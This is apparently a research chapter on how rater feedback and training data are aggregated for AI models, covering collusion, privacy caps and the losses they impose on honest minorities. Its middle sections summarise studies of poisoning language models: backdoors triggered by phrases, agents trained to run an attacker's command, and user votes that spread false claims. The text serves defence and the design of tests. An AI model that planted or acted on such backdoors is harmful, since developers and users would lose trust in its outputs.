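Tang, Yu and Zhao (2018), in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space*, prove that in two or more dimensions, every group-strategyproof rule is a dictatorship if it doesn't use chance and chooses a point whenever everyone reports it. The result assumes that people care about ordinary straight-line distance and may report any point.

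If there are two people and the result lies off the line segment between their ideals, the nearest point on the segment is closer to both of them. If they both report that point, the rule must choose it. So the result has to lie on the segment, and the rest of the proof shows that it must always be the same person's ideal.

A dictatorship can give a result far worse than the best available. If 99 people want one point and the dictator wants another, the total distance between the result and people's ideals is 99 times the lowest possible. Randomising the rule helps a little. If shifting every report by the same amount must shift the result by that amount, a randomised rule can pick points between the reports of two fixed people, but everyone else still has no influence.

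Sui and Boutilier tested median-like rules on real election and facility data and found that groups seldom had a chance to manipulate them and gained little when they did. They assumed that people join a group only if its misreporting produces an outcome they prefer. But an organiser can pay people to join even when the outcome is worse for them, and fake accounts have no preferences to satisfy. Group strategyproofness therefore offers little protection against a data vendor that instructs its staff, even when all positions lie on a single line.

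### How random sampling helps coalitions

Developers often draw a few contributors at random for each training round or each prompt. Suppose 20% of a large pool collude and the developer draws ten people. On average, two of the ten are colluders, but in about 0.64% of rounds colluders form a majority of six or more. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is 99.8%.

The harm colluders can do depends on what a round decides. If ten raters vote on each prompt, the colluders can expect to control about six prompts in 1,000. In federated learning, colluders who form a majority in a single round can replace the whole model, because a median or trimmed mean gives no protection against a majority. Capping the length of the combined update would limit the damage.

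Larger samples make colluding majorities rare. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a formula for a sample size large enough to avoid them in every round. For 1,000 rounds and a 99% chance of success, it gives these sizes:

| Share of the pool that colludes | People to draw each round |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28 |
| 20% | 60 |
| 30% | 150 |
| 40% | 634 |

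The number of rounds matters much less than the share of colluders. If 20% of people collude, running 10,000 rounds raises the sample needed in each round only from 60 people to 71. But a sample of 60 is only just large enough to prevent a colluding majority, so the robust rule has to allow for 29 colluders, or 48%. With a sample of 196, it has to allow for only 69, or 35%, which leaves more weight for honest reports. Larger samples bring little further improvement.

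In one of the paper's experiments, 30 of 150 clients were malicious and training ran for 500 rounds. It failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round.

Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, tested much smaller samples. Five of their 25 clients were malicious, and each client had a 10% chance of joining a round, so a single malicious client could easily form the majority. Standard training methods collapsed during the first pass through the data, even with a robust rule. Otsuka and colleagues had the server store each client's latest update and combine the stored updates with the fresh ones, so that malicious clients make up five of 25 in every round. This kept training stable in most tests, but it worked poorly with some robust rules, and nobody has yet tested it against attacks designed to exploit the stored updates.

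### Coordinated reports that look ordinary

A coalition can bias a robust rule without making extreme reports. Suppose 90 honest people's ideal caution levels are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, and ten colluders all report 0.5. The median rises from 0.40 to about 0.41. No test for outliers would catch the colluders, since some honest people also want 0.5.

A shift of 0.01 hardly matters in one survey, but Otsuka and colleagues explain that small pushes in the same direction can add up over many training rounds until training fails. The usual defence is to average each client's updates over several rounds, which cancels some of the random variation among honest clients and makes colluders easier to detect. Averaging can't remove the variation that comes from real differences of opinion.

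Reports can also be correlated when nobody is colluding. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that distressed raters who share working conditions may skew their ratings in the same direction, and that this skew can survive aggregation and reach the finished model. The argument is mathematical and uses illustrative numbers, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is. But even a weak correlation matters in a large group. If the errors of 200 raters have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average rating is only about as accurate as that of ten independent raters.

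### One cap for each organisation

The organisation-wide cap described earlier is the most direct response to a vendor or campaign group. With a combined ε of 0.1, a vendor can gain at most 0.05 whether it employs ten raters or 10,000. The cap also limits any bias that the staff share because of their working conditions.

A stricter version counts each organisation as one participant. *Distributed Agent-Constrained Truthful Facility Location* (Deligkas, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2026) studies a two-stage process in which each fixed group selects one member's position to represent it, and the outcome is then chosen from those positions.

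Capping each group's influence works against a coalition inside one group but can help one spread across several. Suppose five groups of twenty choose a caution level, each group is represented by its median, and the final result is the median of those five medians. In three groups, eleven people want 0.9 and nine want 0.2. In the other two, everyone wants 0.2. The result is 0.9, although only 33 of the 100 people want it. With many large groups, just over a quarter of the people can be enough. The developer should therefore assign people to groups according to who employs or directs them, rather than let them choose.

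An organisation can also get around the cap by splitting into several companies or asking its members to sign up as individuals, much as donors who face caps turn to other channels. Checks on ownership and payment can catch some of this.

### Honest groups that look coordinated

When a group hides its organisation, the developer can look for reports that resemble each other and reduce their combined weight. For example, a rule could count m identical reports as √m reports, so 100 copies would count as ten.

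Honest people who agree also submit identical reports, so the square-root rule can reduce their influence too. In the survey of 100 people, it would count the seventy who want 0.2 as about 8.4 people and the thirty who want 0.9 as about 5.5. The majority would lose influence even though nobody lied, and the mean would rise from 0.41 to 0.48.

Evidence about how people produced their reports is safer to act on than the reports themselves. A shared payment account, a common set of instructions or a burst of sign-ups from one device is stronger evidence of coordination than a shared opinion. Raters who repeatedly make the same arbitrary choice between nearly identical answers are also worth investigating.

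Even proven coordination isn't always abuse. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) studies people who alter their data together to influence a company's model. In one example, job applicants all add the same formatting tag to their CVs so that a screening system will associate it with a skill employers want. Readers would disagree about whether this is manipulation or collective bargaining.

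Solanki and colleagues found that training with DP-SGD makes organised groups less effective. Their theorem guarantees a group a minimum level of success, which falls as the privacy guarantee gets stricter. A lower minimum doesn't prove that groups achieve less, so their experiments are better evidence. In these, training several neural-network classifiers with DP-SGD reduced the groups' influence. DP-SGD's clipping and noise weaken legitimate groups, such as trade unions, as well as manipulative ones, such as troll farms.

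Capping the influence of small groups may also make it harder to follow the preferences of large ones. In their work on sparse voting, Allouah and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can always recover the shared preferences of a majority of active voters when the remaining voters disagree and most items have few scores.

### Choosing the coalition size

To estimate the coalition size k, a developer can start with the number of people on the largest vendor's payroll, the membership of the most interested campaign and the number of accounts one person could open. The developer can leave out groups that already have their own cap.

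The developer must next choose how much such a group may gain. To limit the gain to 0.05, the group's combined ε must be about 0.1, so each person's ε must be 0.1/k for a coalition of k people. That is 0.01 for a coalition of ten and 0.0005 for a coalition of 200. If the developer publishes a mean caution level with Laplace noise of scale 0.01, a coalition of ten requires 10,000 contributors and a coalition of 200 requires 200,000. In both cases the coalition is 0.1% of the contributors, and the developer can allow for a larger share only by accepting more noise or a larger gain. With the same noise, allowing for a coalition of 1% would mean raising the limit on the gain to 0.46.

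Solanki and colleagues use the term critical mass for the smallest group that achieves a chosen level of success. A developer can estimate it by retraining the model with increasing numbers of coordinated test reports until its behaviour changes. Real coalitions may find a better strategy than the one tested, so they may need fewer people than this estimate.

Paid recruitment makes ε harder to choose. At ε = 0.01, each recruit can raise the chance of a sponsor's preferred outcome by at most 0.005. A recruit could still be worth up to $5,000 to a company that would pay $1 million for that outcome. Reducing this to $10 would require an ε of 0.00002, and few projects have enough contributors to use an ε that small. When a rich sponsor has a stake in the result, the developer also needs identity checks and contracts that penalise paid misreporting.

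Honest groups set an upper limit on k, the size of coalition the cap is meant to withstand. Suppose 300 of 100,000 contributors are nurses who have noticed the same dangerous error in an assistant's answers about drug doses. At ε = 0.001 per person, neither the nurses nor 300 fake accounts can change the probability of any outcome by more than 0.15. If the developer wants the nurses to be able to change the answers reliably, the cap can't also withstand a coalition of 300.

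## Why a few training samples can still change a model

Contributors who supply 0.00016% of the reports in a survey on caution can move the mean by at most 0.0000016. Much of the research on poisoning, which means placing training data to make a model behave as the contributor wants, similarly assumed that someone who wrote a tiny share of a language model's training text would have a tiny effect on the model. It measured an attacker's strength as a percentage of the data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is about 155,000 documents of ordinary length. An attacker would need even more for a larger training set, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew.

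### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption directly. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents were meant to teach the models a backdoor that would make them write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. Because larger models got proportionally more clean text, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

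At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the perplexity of the model's text rose by more than 50 after the trigger phrase, and 250 documents raised it by more than 200. Halving or doubling the amount of clean training text for the two smaller models made little difference.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples needed depended little on the size of the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, learned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. According to a formula fitted to these results, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the model switch to German after a trigger phrase more than 80% of the time,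 whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The number of samples needed to change a model depends on how the developer trains it. When Souly and colleagues made GPT-3.5-turbo's training steps sixteen times as large, the number fell from 90 to 20. So although 250 documents worked in one set of experiments, fewer might be enough under other training settings. One person could write 250 documents, or generate them in an afternoon.

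### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A developer normally trains a model further after pretraining, and this can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that clean preference training switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. In GPT-3.5-turbo, about 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the success rate to below 30%. But a developer can only do this for behaviours they have thought of.

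In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, however, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of poisoned pretraining data can persist through clean later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Poisoned text, 0.1% of the pretraining data, taught the agents to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage of later training, and on 92.7% after the last. The smallest model ended at 13%.

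This behaviour also took far more than 250 documents. In these experiments, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with the less effective trigger, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also planted a backdoor in an agent. Across its 161 fine-tuning runs, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but no attack worked with fewer than 750.

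Souly and colleagues warn that they tested only a narrow set of behaviours and did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic later training. Several experiments now support their main finding, that extra clean data gives little protection, but the figure of 250 poisoned samples applies to one simple behaviour. Hu and colleagues kept the amount of pretraining data fixed, so their results don't show whether the number of poisoned samples needed for a complex behaviour also stays constant as the data grows.

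### One user's votes

A chatbot user has less control over training data than someone who writes a pretraining document, because the model writes the answers and the user can only choose the prompts and vote. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one such user could still change the model for everyone in *LLM Hypnosis*. They simulated a user who prompts a model in a way that sometimes produces a false or harmful answer and then votes for that answer. They mixed 200 of these examples with 1,800 examples of ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the result.

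The trained model then answered multiple-choice questions without the user's special prompts. It chose a false claim about an invented animal 51% or 65% of the time, depending on which prompts the user had written, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a standard test of general knowledge did not meaningfully decline, so a developer relying on such tests would not have noticed the change.

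Adding more ordinary feedback did little to reduce the effect. With 100 malicious examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The malicious examples made up about 1% of the data but raised that rate by 39 percentage points.

The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In nearly all the tests on invented animals and false news, its answers reflected what it had learned before. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The exception was code. After the usual 200 malicious examples, the model wrote code with a chosen security flaw in 60% of its open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training a model to favour something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact. Most of their tests used a training method that learns from single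 votes, but with DPO they report effects of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones.

One enthusiastic user could easily cast 100 votes, so the amount of feedback is realistic. The rest of the setting is less realistic, because the models were small, the feedback was simulated, and the experiments did not include the filters a company might use. Companies also don't always train on votes directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a commercial chat model, found that models predicting users' thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training target because of flaws such as favouring long answers and flattery. The developers used them only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers. But OpenAI used a reward signal based on users' clicks in 2025, so user feedback can feed directly into training, though nobody has shown this attack working on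 a commercial system.

### Why clean data fails to dilute a rare sample

Poisoned samples keep their effect because most clean data is unrelated to them. Suppose a developer fits a reward model to n comparisons. One feature is 1 if a response mentions a certain product and 0 otherwise. In each of ten planted comparisons, only the preferred response mentions the product, and the two responses are otherwise evenly matched. No other comparison involves the product, so the others don't affect that feature's weight, a.

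 Training settles where the penalty on large weights balances the pull of the planted comparisons:

λa = (10/n) · σ(−a).

The table shows the probability the fitted model then gives to a response that mentions the product when compared with an equally good one that doesn't.

| Comparisons in total | Fixed penalty, λ = 0.01 | Weakening penalty, λ = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 50.1% | 84% |
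| 10,000,000 | 50.0% | 84% |

When the penalty is fixed, adding data dilutes the planted comparisons until they hardly matter. But if the penalty weakens as data accumulates, their effect depends only on how many there are, not on the total amount of data. Large networks are probably closer to the second case, because they have enough capacity to fit a rare example without fitting other examples much worse.

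The same example shows that average influence is a poor measure of targeted influence. If one prompt in a million concerns the product, the planted comparisons affect about one answer in a million. A developer who measures the average change across ordinary prompts will find nothing. But a company that sells the product may care only about those answers, and it gets most of what it wants. Average scores on standard benchmarks also barely differed in Hu and colleagues' experiments, at 58.5% for the poisoned models of the largest size and 58.3% for the clean model.

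### When more clean data does help

Clean data protects a model from poisoned data when both cover the same inputs. If 990 honest comparisons also involved the product and split evenly, the ten planted ones would raise the share favouring the product only from 50% to 50.5%.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) derives a version of this contrast in a simplified regression model. Each training example concerns one of many separate directions, which act roughly like topics. When each topic has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can dominate it, and the poisoned share α determines how many topics the model gets wrong. When every topic has plenty of clean examples, the poisoned ones are spread thinly across the topics and do less damage to each.

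The learner in this model cuts off extreme values at whatever level works best for a given poisoned share, α. For one assumed frequency of extreme values, the damage is proportional to √α when clean examples are scarce and to α when they are plentiful. Cutting α to a hundredth therefore cuts the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second.

Halder and colleagues measure damage as the average error on clean data, not as an attacker's success in producing a chosen behaviour, so their theory neither predicts nor contradicts the figure of 250 documents. They also present the link to language models as a hypothesis. The idea that carries over is that the amount of clean data per topic matters more than the total.

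However, diluting a text in more training data can reduce how well a model memorises it. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, repeating each text a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised these texts less well than models of the same size trained on 100 billion.

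One possible explanation is that passages and biographies are made of ordinary words, so other text keeps adjusting what the model predicts after them, but not what it predicts after a strange trigger phrase. Model size may also play a part, because Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorise a text from fewer copies, and Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size and data together. But size can't be the whole explanation, because they also varied the amount of data for models of a fixed size and saw little effect.

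### What privacy would require

Differential privacy covers rare outcomes as well as average ones, so it can limit targeted influence. By the gain formula, limiting the gain from 250 documents to 0.05 requires a combined ε of about 0.1, or 0.0004 per document. VaultGemma's ε of 2 per 1,024-token sequence is 5,000 times as large. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would fill at least 410 such sequences, and even the tighter calculation for VaultGemma stopped giving a useful limit at 22 sequences. VaultGemma's guarantee therefore doesn't rule out the attack, though the attack might still fail.

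The figure of 0.0004 is for the worst case, in which the outcome the attacker wants already has about a 50% chance of happening. Honest training would almost never produce a model that writes gibberish after one particular phrase. If the chance is one in a million, an ε of 0.04 per document keeps it to about 2% even with 250 poisoned documents, provided δ is small enough. This limit is a hundred times looser than 0.0004, but still much stricter than VaultGemma's.

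However, a developer can't verify the one-in-a-million figure, and many targets are much more likely than that from the start. Hillel and colleagues' model already chose the false financial news 34% of the time before anyone tampered with the feedback. The stricter figure is the relevant one for claims that a model might well have accepted anyway.

Limiting how much each source can supply takes fewer resources than the voting among separately trained models described earlier. If a developer accepts at most ten documents from any one author or website, an attacker needs 25 authors or websites to place 250 documents. This makes the attack harder but, unlike the certificates that voting provides, doesn't guarantee anything about individual answers.

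### Testing with planted samples

A developer who can't prove a useful bound can at least measure how few samples it takes to change the model. Wei and colleagues' design is a good starting point because random assignment separates the effect of the planted texts from the effects of the other data.

Suppose a developer wants to test a reward model and the assistant trained on it. They invent sixty harmless topics, such as fictional towns, and one false claim about each. They randomly assign ten topics to each of six levels, with 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 planted comparisons that favour the topic's claim. They then train a test copy of the assistant, which never reaches users, and ask it about all sixty topics. The ten topics without planted comparisons show how often the assistant would make such claims anyway.

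The experiments in this section suggest several precautions:

- Test the finished assistant as well as the earlier stages. In Hu and colleagues' models, the backdoor was barely visible after pretraining and emerged only when clean fine-tuning taught the models the chat format.
- Ask open-ended questions as well as multiple-choice ones, since Hillel and colleagues got very different answers from the two.
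- Spread the planted samples through training, and repeat the test with all of them near the end. Wei and colleagues found that texts planted only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while texts planted in the last quarter left a stronger trace.
- Test at full size if possible. In both Hu and colleagues' and Wei and colleagues' experiments, larger models were easier to influence, so a pass on a small model may not carry over.
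- Include some common topics. If planted samples fail there but succeed on rare ones, the developer knows where more honest data would help most.

If a test shows that 16 comparisons are enough to teach the assistant a false claim about a fictional town, that is strong evidence that a limit of 50 comparisons per rater lets one rater decide what the assistant says about three such topics. The developer could lower the limit, restrict how many comparisons one rater may supply on the same topic, or collect more honest comparisons on rare topics.

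A pass is weaker evidence, partly because the test covers only a sample of topics. If 16 comparisons fail to change the model on any of ten topics, up to a quarter of similar topics could still be vulnerable, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they fail on all of sixty topics, that upper limit falls to about 5%. Both figures apply only to samples like the ones tested, and an attacker may write more effective ones. Wei and colleagues likewise note that their own basic tests give only a lower bound on what a model has memorised.

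A developer also cannot use a planted-sample test to find out whether somebody has already poisoned the model. The test measures how easily the model learns a rare behaviour during training, using topics the developer chose. To find a real backdoor, the developer would have to ask about the right topic or type the right phrase, and the attacker may be the only person who knows it.

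## What honest minorities lose

The nurses in the coalition example faced the same limit as fake accounts, as would any honest minority under a rule that uses only reports. If k honest dissenters send the same reports that k liars would, the rule receives the same list and gives each outcome the same probability in both cases, so a cap on the liars' influence also limits the dissenters' influence.

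Suppose thirty people with a rare illness all report that an assistant's advice about it is dangerous. If each has an ε of 0.01, their combined ε is 0.3, so they can change the probability of any outcome by at most 15 percentage points, even if they are right. If the advice had a 10% chance of being corrected without their reports, they can raise that chance to at most 13.5%.

This limit depends on the number of dissenters, not their share of the contributors. A group of 3,000 has a combined ε of 30, too high to meaningfully limit its influence, even if it is only 0.3% of a million contributors. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that such a group has any influence. 3,000 dissenters out of 10,000 have as little effect on the median caution level as 30 out of 100. What larger minorities lose therefore depends on how each method treats unusual reports.

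When people disagree about the same prompt and everyone gets the same answer, somebody will be disappointed with or without a cap. The cap matters most to people who ask about different things or write differently from most users, because a model could serve them well without serving anyone else worse.

### What clipping does to the thirty

A developer can find the mean caution level by training. Each person pulls the level towards their own report with a force equal to the distance, and the pulls balance at the mean. Clipping limits each pull to C. With seventy people at 0.2 and thirty at 0.9, and C below 0.49, only the thirty hit the limit. The pulls then balance when

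70 · (level − 0.2) = 30 · C.

The table leaves out noise. Its last column shows what happens if one of the seventy switches to reporting 0.9.

| Clipping level C | Result | Shift caused by one switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.0002 |

Lower clipping turns the mean into the median, and the thirty lose their influence at the same time as the lone liar.

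A developer can cause this by accident by using adaptive clipping, which resets the clipping level C during training to match the typical gradient. In an example from *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025), 60% of the data is at 0 and 40% is at 1. As the estimate approaches 0, the majority's gradients shrink, and the clipping level shrinks with them. The minority's gradients stay large, but clipping cuts them to the same size as the majority's. The estimate ends at 0, although the true mean is 0.4.

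### Unequal accuracy under privacy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show that private training reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. In their most detailed experiment, they cut the number of 8s in a set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500, trained a small network on the set, and compared its accuracy on 8s with its accuracy on 2s, which remained common.

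| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Private (ε = 6.23) | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone gave 93% accuracy on the 8s, and so did noise alone. The 8s' unclipped gradients were large enough to overcome the noise, and their clipped gradients could still add up over many steps when there was no noise. With both clipping and noise, the two or three 8s in a typical batch could together push a weight by at most 2 or 3, while the noise on each of the 431,000 weights had a standard deviation of 0.8. Longer training did not close the gap.

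At ε = 6.23 per image, 500 images have a combined ε of over 3,000, so the privacy guarantee set no meaningful limit on their influence, yet the model still learned them badly. Zhao and colleagues make the point more generally that the limits privacy sets on groups are too weak to explain the losses researchers observe.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar gaps for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Group size wasn't the only factor. In a test on wildlife photographs, the private model did well on reptiles, a fairly rare class. These experiments measured how often a model gave the right label, not how well it followed a group's preferences. They are most relevant to groups who ask about unusual subjects or use unusual language.

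Noise can also favour small groups. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023), a survey, describes a study of school funding based on census data with noise added for privacy. Small districts often received too much, and larger ones could receive too little. One cause is that agencies replace impossible negative counts with zero, which raises small counts on average.

### Why rare examples matter

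*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why a learner that ignores rare examples makes more mistakes. It treats a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles. In one calculation, with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. The best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't memorise the labels of those single examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

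A lone example may come from a subpopulation that will turn up again, or it may be a one-off or a mistake. Feldman argues that a learner can't tell which from a single example, so it has to memorise the useless ones to avoid missing the useful ones. A shared model has the same problem with a minority of one (k = 1), because it can't tell whether that person is an honest dissenter or a liar.

Privacy prevents this kind of memorisation. Suppose an example is equally likely to have any of ten labels, and the other data don't help predict which one. At ε = 0.1, a private model gives the correct label at most 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

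Feldman also calculated how the loss of accuracy differs between groups. With privacy equivalent to ε = 1.8, a group with 50,000 examples and 5,000 subpopulations has an error rate about 1.5 points above the best possible. The gap is 3.5 points for a group with 10,000 examples and the same number of subpopulations. It is 3.1 points for a group with 50,000 examples but 25,000 subpopulations, so a large group can also lose a lot of accuracy if its members vary widely.

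This theory does not cover clipping or noise, but *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses both in a two-layer neural network. Each example combines a feature shared by its whole class with a pattern of its own. With ordinary training, the network can recognise unusual examples by memorising such patterns, but clipping slows the memorisation and noise disrupts it. As noise increases, the paper's upper limit on the error rises faster for unusual examples than for the data as a whole.

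The experiments are better evidence than the comparison of upper limits, which doesn't prove that the actual errors differ in the same way. On handwritten digits and small photographs, ordinary training was about equally accurate on typical and unusual images, while private training at ε = 8 did markedly worse on the unusual ones. On artificial data with a strong shared feature, private training was nearly as accurate as ordinary training. A minority may therefore lose little if its examples share clear features with everyone else's.

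### When honest sources differ

Trimming discards unusual reports, and other robust rules treat them as likely errors. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when honest sources differ, though in checking a language model for bias rather than training one. Twenty honest auditors each had a different collection of biographies and measured how often the model predicted a certain occupation for men and for women. The model passed as fair if the combined results put the gap between the two rates at 0.05 or less.

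In one case the true gap was 0.148, so the model should have failed. With no liars, taking the median of the auditors' rates passed it in 15% of runs, and a trimmed mean passed it in 20%. The researchers then tested ten honest auditors with three adversaries. When the auditors' data were nearly alike, the median's error was below 0.03. When the data differed most, the median's error reached 0.26 and the trimmed mean's 0.17.

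Part of this error arose instead because both rules counted every auditor equally, even those with few biographies of one sex. Adding up the auditors' raw counts would have given the exact gap if everyone was honest, but one adversary could then make the model pass in 40% of runs.

Biswas and colleagues did better by comparing each auditor's figures with that auditor's earlier ones, which kept the error between 0.019 and 0.045. This avoids the symmetry because the rule uses more than a single report. It worked against adversaries who kept adjusting their figures, but someone who told the same lie in every round would look consistent.

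Voting across separately trained models hides minorities in another way. Suppose 30% of 10,000 people hold a minority view, and everyone is assigned at random to one of 250 groups of 40. If each group's model adopts its group's majority view, the minority view has only a 0.24% chance of winning in any given group, so the vote will be about 249 to 1. The developer sees a nearly unanimous vote and a certificate that the answer withstands over 100 false reports, although 3,000 people disagree with it.

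According to Ferry and colleagues, noisy voting still creates smaller accuracy gaps between groups than DP-SGD does at similar privacy levels. They also describe a partial remedy, in which each model outputs its confidence in every answer instead of only its top choice. If these confidences matched opinion within the groups, the average would show the 30%. But a single liar, who would rarely have changed a group's vote, could then shift the average slightly every time.

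### When tighter clipping helps

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy at a Price*, found that a lower clipping level can reduce the accuracy gap between groups. In one test, they trained a model to predict people's incomes and compared its accuracy for men and women. With a clipping level of C = 10, the gap began to widen once ε fell to about 1. With C = 1, it didn't widen until ε was about 0.1. They found similar patterns in bank data and handwritten digits.

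Their explanation is that a lower clipping level, C, needs less noise for the same ε. In standard private training, a lower C also makes each training step smaller, which may explain some of the effect.

This is compatible with clipping doing harm elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues explain that lowering the clipping threshold helps when noise causes most of the error and hurts when clipping does. In the caution example, cutting C from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the noise by roughly 80% but moves the noiseless result from 0.41 to 0.24. The thirty are probably better off if the noise was typically 0.5 initially, but not if it was 0.01, because the noiseless result then drops by 0.17 while the noise falls by only about 0.008.

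Yang and colleagues also found that the gap disappears under extreme noise, because the model then performs badly for everyone. So a developer should check each group's accuracy as well as the difference between groups.

### Remedies and what they reopen

The simplest remedy is to set a lower bound on the adaptive clipping level. On two image datasets, Zhao and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on the worst-served class by over 10 points and beat a fixed clipping level by 5 points. A bound of 0.1 worked nearly as well as one tuned for each dataset. The advantage was less consistent at the very low values of ε that limit the gain from lying.

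Raising the bound C doesn't change ε, but it lets people who misreport influence the result as much as honest dissenters do. In the table above, a bound of 0.5 restores the mean of 0.41, but it also lets one person who switches their report move the result 35 times as far as at C = 0.01.

A developer can instead give small groups a looser cap. Ferry and colleagues describe methods that set a different clipping level for each group, and Feldman suggests different privacy parameters. If each of the thirty patients' ε rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the most they could together change a probability would rise from 0.15 to 0.91.

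A looser cap for patients gives everyone else a reason to claim to be one. Each person who does so can gain up to 0.05 instead of 0.005. If just 1% of 10,000 other contributors lie about being patients, they outnumber the real ones by more than three to one. The developer would have to verify who is a patient, and some patients may refuse to be verified. The looser cap also gives patients weaker privacy than everyone else, though they may have more to keep private.

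Oversampling can mean copying the minority's existing reports or recruiting more of its members. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that copying invalidates DP-SGD's usual privacy calculation. Using ten copies of each report effectively loosens the cap on each patient's influence and raises the patient's ε from 0.01 to 0.1. A developer who forgets to recalculate will publish an ε ten times too low.

Recruiting is better because it strengthens the group without raising anyone's individual limit. With 300 patients at ε = 0.01, the group can again change a probability by up to 0.91. However, a company or campaign could supply the recruits. Recruiting also gives the developer power over contested questions. If the developer invites forty more people who want a caution level of 0.9, the mean rises from 0.41 to 0.55 even though nobody has changed their mind. Extra recruitment is therefore easier to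 justify for subjects that only the group knows about than for disputes between groups.

Where people can reasonably have different assistants, separate outputs avoid the conflict. The seventy could get a caution level of 0.2 and the thirty 0.9. Self-interested outsiders would have little reason to distort a version they don't use, but a saboteur could do more damage in a small group, because one person can move a mean of thirty reports by up to 0.033, compared with 0.01 for 100. Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 would have a scale of 0.33 for the group of thirty, which is too much for the result to be useful, so private versions need groups of thousands. People may also lie to get a version meant for others, for example by claiming to be nurses to get franker answers about drugs. A false claim about a medicine should still be corrected in every version.

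None of these remedies can distinguish an honest report from a false one, because that takes evidence from outside the reports. If thirty patients say that an assistant's advice is dangerous, a doctor can check the advice, and then one correct report is enough. The developer could keep the cap on automatic training and send unusual but serious complaints to experts, though a campaign could still flood them.

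### When some people have more at stake

Equal caps give a patient who depends on the advice no more influence than someone who is curious. In the caution example, suppose each person's loss is their distance from the chosen level times their stake in the outcome. If all stakes are equal, 0.2 gives the lowest total loss. Once each of the thirty has more than about 2.3 times (70/30) the stake of each of the seventy, 0.9 is best. An ordinary median chooses 0.2 in both cases. Averaging gives the thirty some weight, but that weight depends on how far away their ideal is, not on their stakes.

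The best argument for equal caps is that it is hard to verify how much each person has at stake. Quadratic voting discourages people from exaggerating their stakes, but it makes them spend credits to avoid a serious harm. Equal caps also mean the developer doesn't have to rank people's interests, which is a good reason to use them for matters of taste such as formality.

The argument for capping everyone equally is weaker when the developer can confirm that a decision affects some people far more than others. For example, the developer doesn't need self-reported ratings to know that blind users depend on image descriptions. It could give verified blind users a looser cap on decisions about image descriptions and the same cap as everyone else on other decisions. This would limit what someone could gain by pretending to be blind, though the developer would still have to decide who qualifies.

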